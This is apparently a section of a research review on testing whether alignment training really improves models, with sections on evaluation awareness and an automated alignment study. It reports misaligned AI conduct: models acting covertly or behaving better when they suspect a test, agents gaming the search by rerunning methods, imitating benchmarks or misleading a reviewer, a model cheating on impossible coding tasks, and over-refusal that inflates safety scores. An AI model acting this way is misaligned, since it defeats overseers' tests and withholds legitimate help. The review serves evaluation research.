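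A high correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test invalid. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion, and such a wide range produces higher correlations than a set of similar models would. More capable models may also really be less likely to repeat misconceptions. But a claim that training made a student better aligned requires a larger gain than its capability would predict. Suppose that, among other models, each extra point of capability goes with two extra points on a safety test. If the student is 5 points more capable than its teacher and scores 12 points higher on the safety test, capability accounts for 10 of those 12 points.

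A test can also be designed to control for knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by whether a model contradicts its own belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but no more honest.

More recent work has found problems with what safety tests measure, even when they don't track capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, yet its rankings resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. The tests may still be sound, since "bias" covers several kinds of behavior, but a student's lead on one of them is weak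 evidence that it is less biased in general.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It tested 37 alignment behaviors and found that they share a general factor, so models that did well on one tended to do well on others. The results may differ because *Pressure Reveals Character* tested every behavior within one framework, while Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks by many teams. They found that a shared format could matter more than a shared concept, so a model that handles one framework's scenarios well could appear better aligned in general.

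Some safety scores don't even require a model to tell safe from unsafe. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, point out that a program which always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, the F1 score. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower. If π is the share of records that are unsafe, the program's score is

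F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, this gives 0.69. Averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe records gives the same program 0.5, no better than guessing.

A lack of capability can look like safety too. On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of 18 models, though it was one of the weakest. The score is one minus the share of the task that the agent completed, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B also recognized only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. If a small student seems less harmful than its larger teacher, researchers should count refusals and failed attempts separately.

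### When a model recognizes a test

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against deception before acting (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The training was meant to reduce *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. On 26 evaluations unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

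The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, a recognition called *evaluation awareness*. To measure its effect, the researchers edited the models' reasoning to describe the situation as either a test or real. Covert actions became less common in the first case and more common in the second. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

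To see how large this effect could be, suppose a model acts covertly 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 40% of cases, its overall rate is 12.8%. If training raises that share to 90%, the rate falls to 3.8%, even though the model's behavior in each situation hasn't changed. To reach 0.4% in this way, a model would have to suspect a test almost every time and almost never act covertly when it did. Awareness of being tested could explain all of o3's improvement only if the model recognized tests far more often than it mentioned them.

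That is possible, because a model can represent the difference between a test and ordinary use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separated prompts about talking to a real user from prompts about talking to an AI evaluator. Using the direction from each model's best layer, they could pick out the test prompt from a pair of one test prompt and one real prompt more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of evaluation awareness.

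The direction may partly reflect topic or style, because the real prompts came from user conversations and the test prompts came from MASK. Heidari and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, and the models talked more about being in a test. This is better evidence that the direction concerns evaluation, but it doesn't show that the models behave better because of it.

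Training can also change a model's awareness of being tested. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses showing any sign of this awareness rose from 0.5% before fine-tuning to 3.7% after. Researchers should therefore measure awareness in both the student and the teacher, or in the student before and after training. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

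Knowing that it is being tested can change a model's behavior even when nobody has trained it to respond that way. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models it studied became less willing to start a war when told explicitly that they were in an alignment test. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. Real tests seldom state their purpose, so the effect could be smaller when a model only suspects it is being tested. But the experiment is easy to repeat with a student and its teacher. If the student is safer than its teacher only when the prompt mentions a test, training has made it more responsive to scrutiny.

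*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures models' awareness of being tested by counting how often they mention a test unprompted and by asking them to tell records of tests from records of real use. The second measure shows whether a model can recognize a test, not whether it does so while working. The study notes that some awareness may be unavoidable, because a model may reasonably doubt that anyone would give it a high-stakes task that models don't yet do.

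*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the problem. Suppose one model behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. If every test contains such signs, the two models will give the same results however many tests are run. This holds whether the second model is strategic or has just learned habits that depend on features of the tests. The argument doesn't rule out evidence from other sources, such as records of real use or the model's internal activations.

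### Ten failures and no stronger teacher

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, used many of these controls. For each of ten alignment failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for ways to fix it. The agents read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

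For each failure, the agents tried to raise the student's scores on three to five benchmarks. The measure for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

This measure resembles PGR, but its baseline is the untrained student and its ceiling is a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which rewards improving all of them. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks gives an overall score of 32%, while the ordinary average is 55%.

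| Failure | Behavior | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
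| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The students had no better-aligned model to imitate. A monitor checked each method's code and rejected any that used text from the agent or from another more capable model. About three-quarters of the methods used the student's own outputs as training data. For deception, the best method first collected the student's answers to factual questions to find out what it believed. It then trained the student to give the same answers when the prompt added pressure to lie.

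A student could have learned from this training to contradict everything in its prompt. The method therefore included pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true. The student had to accept the true statement and correct the false one. The new behavior drew on knowledge the student already had, as in weak-to-strong generalization, although Claude designed the training.

These results compare each student with an earlier version of itself, so they don't show that a student surpassed its teacher. They are more useful as an example of how to check that an improvement in alignment is real.

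### What each control rules out

**Several benchmarks.** Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The resulting method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for this failure. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the student got worse on the second. If the researchers had looked only at the InjecAgent result, they would have concluded that the method generalized.

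**A held-out benchmark.** The agents never saw the held-out benchmark or knew which one it was, so they couldn't tailor a method to it. On all ten failures, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained student on the held-out benchmark. For power seeking, though, the held-out test was a set of unseen games from a benchmark used in the search, so that result is weaker evidence of improvement in other situations.

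**Capability limits.** Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the student's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following was entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so this rule would often miss a 10-point drop. Instruction following fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five of them. Ten falls out of ten would be very unlikely if training had no real effect, although some of the students shared a base model and therefore a baseline score. The claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes work "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the limits rule out a collapse but do not establish that capability is unchanged.

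Even a check for collapse is worthwhile. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier project on automated safety training, found that settings which worked for one model cut another's score on a knowledge test from 46% to 12%.

**Behavioral audits.** A benchmark asks fixed questions, whereas a behavioral audit tries to provoke a behavior in conversation. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one language model invents a scenario and talks to the student, and a judge then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained students were safer in almost every comparison, so they are unlikely to have learned only the benchmarks' formats. The researchers also had not used the audits to choose these methods.

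The audits also show that a higher benchmark score doesn't always mean safer behavior. The researchers ranked the deception methods by benchmark score and audited four of them.

| Deception method | Petri score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 7.5 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 |
| Winner | 5.7 |

The lowest-ranked method slightly improved the benchmark scores but made the student more deceptive in the audit. The top-ranked method did no better in the audit than one from the middle of the ranking, so the gains between the middle and the top may have improved scores without improving behavior. Chen and colleagues note that four methods are too few to tell. A score of 5.7 out of 10 still indicates a lot of deception.

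The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original students, so they don't depend on the quirks of one small model. However, the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

**Refusal and awareness limits.** In separate week-long runs, agents trained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters to improve on ten kinds of behavior at once. The agents used Petri scores to guide the search, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers therefore rejected any model that refused more harmless requests or mentioned tests more often than before training. The best 32-billion-parameter model within these limits scored 21.6% on a combined measure of the gaps closed. Another scored 48.0%, but it and every model that scored between the two refused too many harmless requests. Without the refusal limit, the 48.0% model would have appeared more than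 twice as successful, even though it was mostly more reluctant to help.

The limit on awareness is weaker, because the judge saw only what the model wrote. Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that such a judge could miss a model that recognizes tests without mentioning them.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar control into their data by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones. For sycophancy, the user rejected a correct answer in some conversations and pointed out a real mistake in others. A student that never changed its answer would pass when the user was wrong but fail when the user was right. On types of conversation kept out of training, their student failed 5.3% of the conversations where the user was wrong and 1.1% of those where the user was right.

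### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The checkpoint was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could only create training data and could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours.

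The best solution used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's Petri score and a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The solution therefore achieved about 90% of the released model's improvement.

Anthropic calls the solution about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. However, the trial measured only ten failures, while production training has to cover many other behaviors. The checkpoint had already learned from some alignment-related data, so the 2,400 examples were not all of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 also chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which favors that solution over the released model.

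The trial is still encouraging for weak-to-strong alignment because it suggests that a model can design useful training for a slightly more capable one. It does not show that the student became better aligned than Sonnet 5, which would require auditing Sonnet 5 in the same scenarios. A difference of two index points is also much smaller than the gap that people overseeing a superhuman model would face.

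### How far the results support automated alignment

Choosing the best of about 150 methods for each failure probably inflated the search scores somewhat. This particularly affects the comparison with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

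A second monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, agents reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In ten they imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The rate of cheating also depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks.

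The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Half an hour of training may produce a habit that later training removes. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to please its grader, which gives some reason to worry. Researchers could test this by putting trained and untrained copies of a student through the same further training, then auditing both again.

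Anthropic describes the results as "early positive signals" that automated alignment training could soon be practical. Bowkis and colleagues are much more pessimistic about automating alignment research as a whole. They argue that it could make a dangerous model look safe even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and audits. People may consistently misjudge what the results of these tests imply about real behavior.

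Automating research could make such errors harder to find. Training an AI researcher on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss, and the AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but an alignment error might not be noticed until a dangerous model has been released.

Chen and colleagues reply that they chose a task where a benchmark score, rather than a person's fallible judgment, determines whether a fix works. That is a good answer to the worry that reviewers will approve bad methods, but people still have to decide whether the benchmarks and audits represent the behavior they care about. Much of the evidence also depends on related Claude models. They proposed the methods, checked the code, conducted the audits and looked for cheating, so a blind spot they share could affect every stage.

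The two positions are compatible if Anthropic's optimism applies only to failures that researchers already know how to measure. For those, the study is good evidence that automated search can find useful fixes. It is much less reassuring about failures that nobody has measured, a limitation that Chen and colleagues also list.

### The evidence each property requires

Researchers should test a student and its teacher on the same scenarios, using enough of them to detect a difference in failure rates large enough to matter. They should not have used those scenarios to choose the student. The table lists what else each claim requires.

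| Claim about the student | Evidence needed | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| More honest | Contradicts its own stated beliefs less often under pressure | Knowing more facts |
| More open about uncertainty | Lower calibration error, with confidence that separates its right answers from its wrong ones | Higher accuracy, or hedging every answer |
| Less sycophantic | Keeps correct answers when users object and changes wrong ones when users are right | Stubbornness |
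| More harmless | Gives less help with harmful requests, including disguised ones, and answers as many harmless ones | Refusing more, or lacking the skill to do harm |
| Less biased | Treats people who differ only in demographic group alike, on several kinds of task | Better reading and reasoning |
| More resistant to prompt injection | Ignores several kinds of hidden instruction and still follows the user's | Following instructions less well |
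| Less likely to act covertly | Similar behavior with and without signs of a test, supported by records of real use | Recognizing tests |
| Lastingly better on any of these | The same advantage after further training on other tasks | A habit that later training removes |
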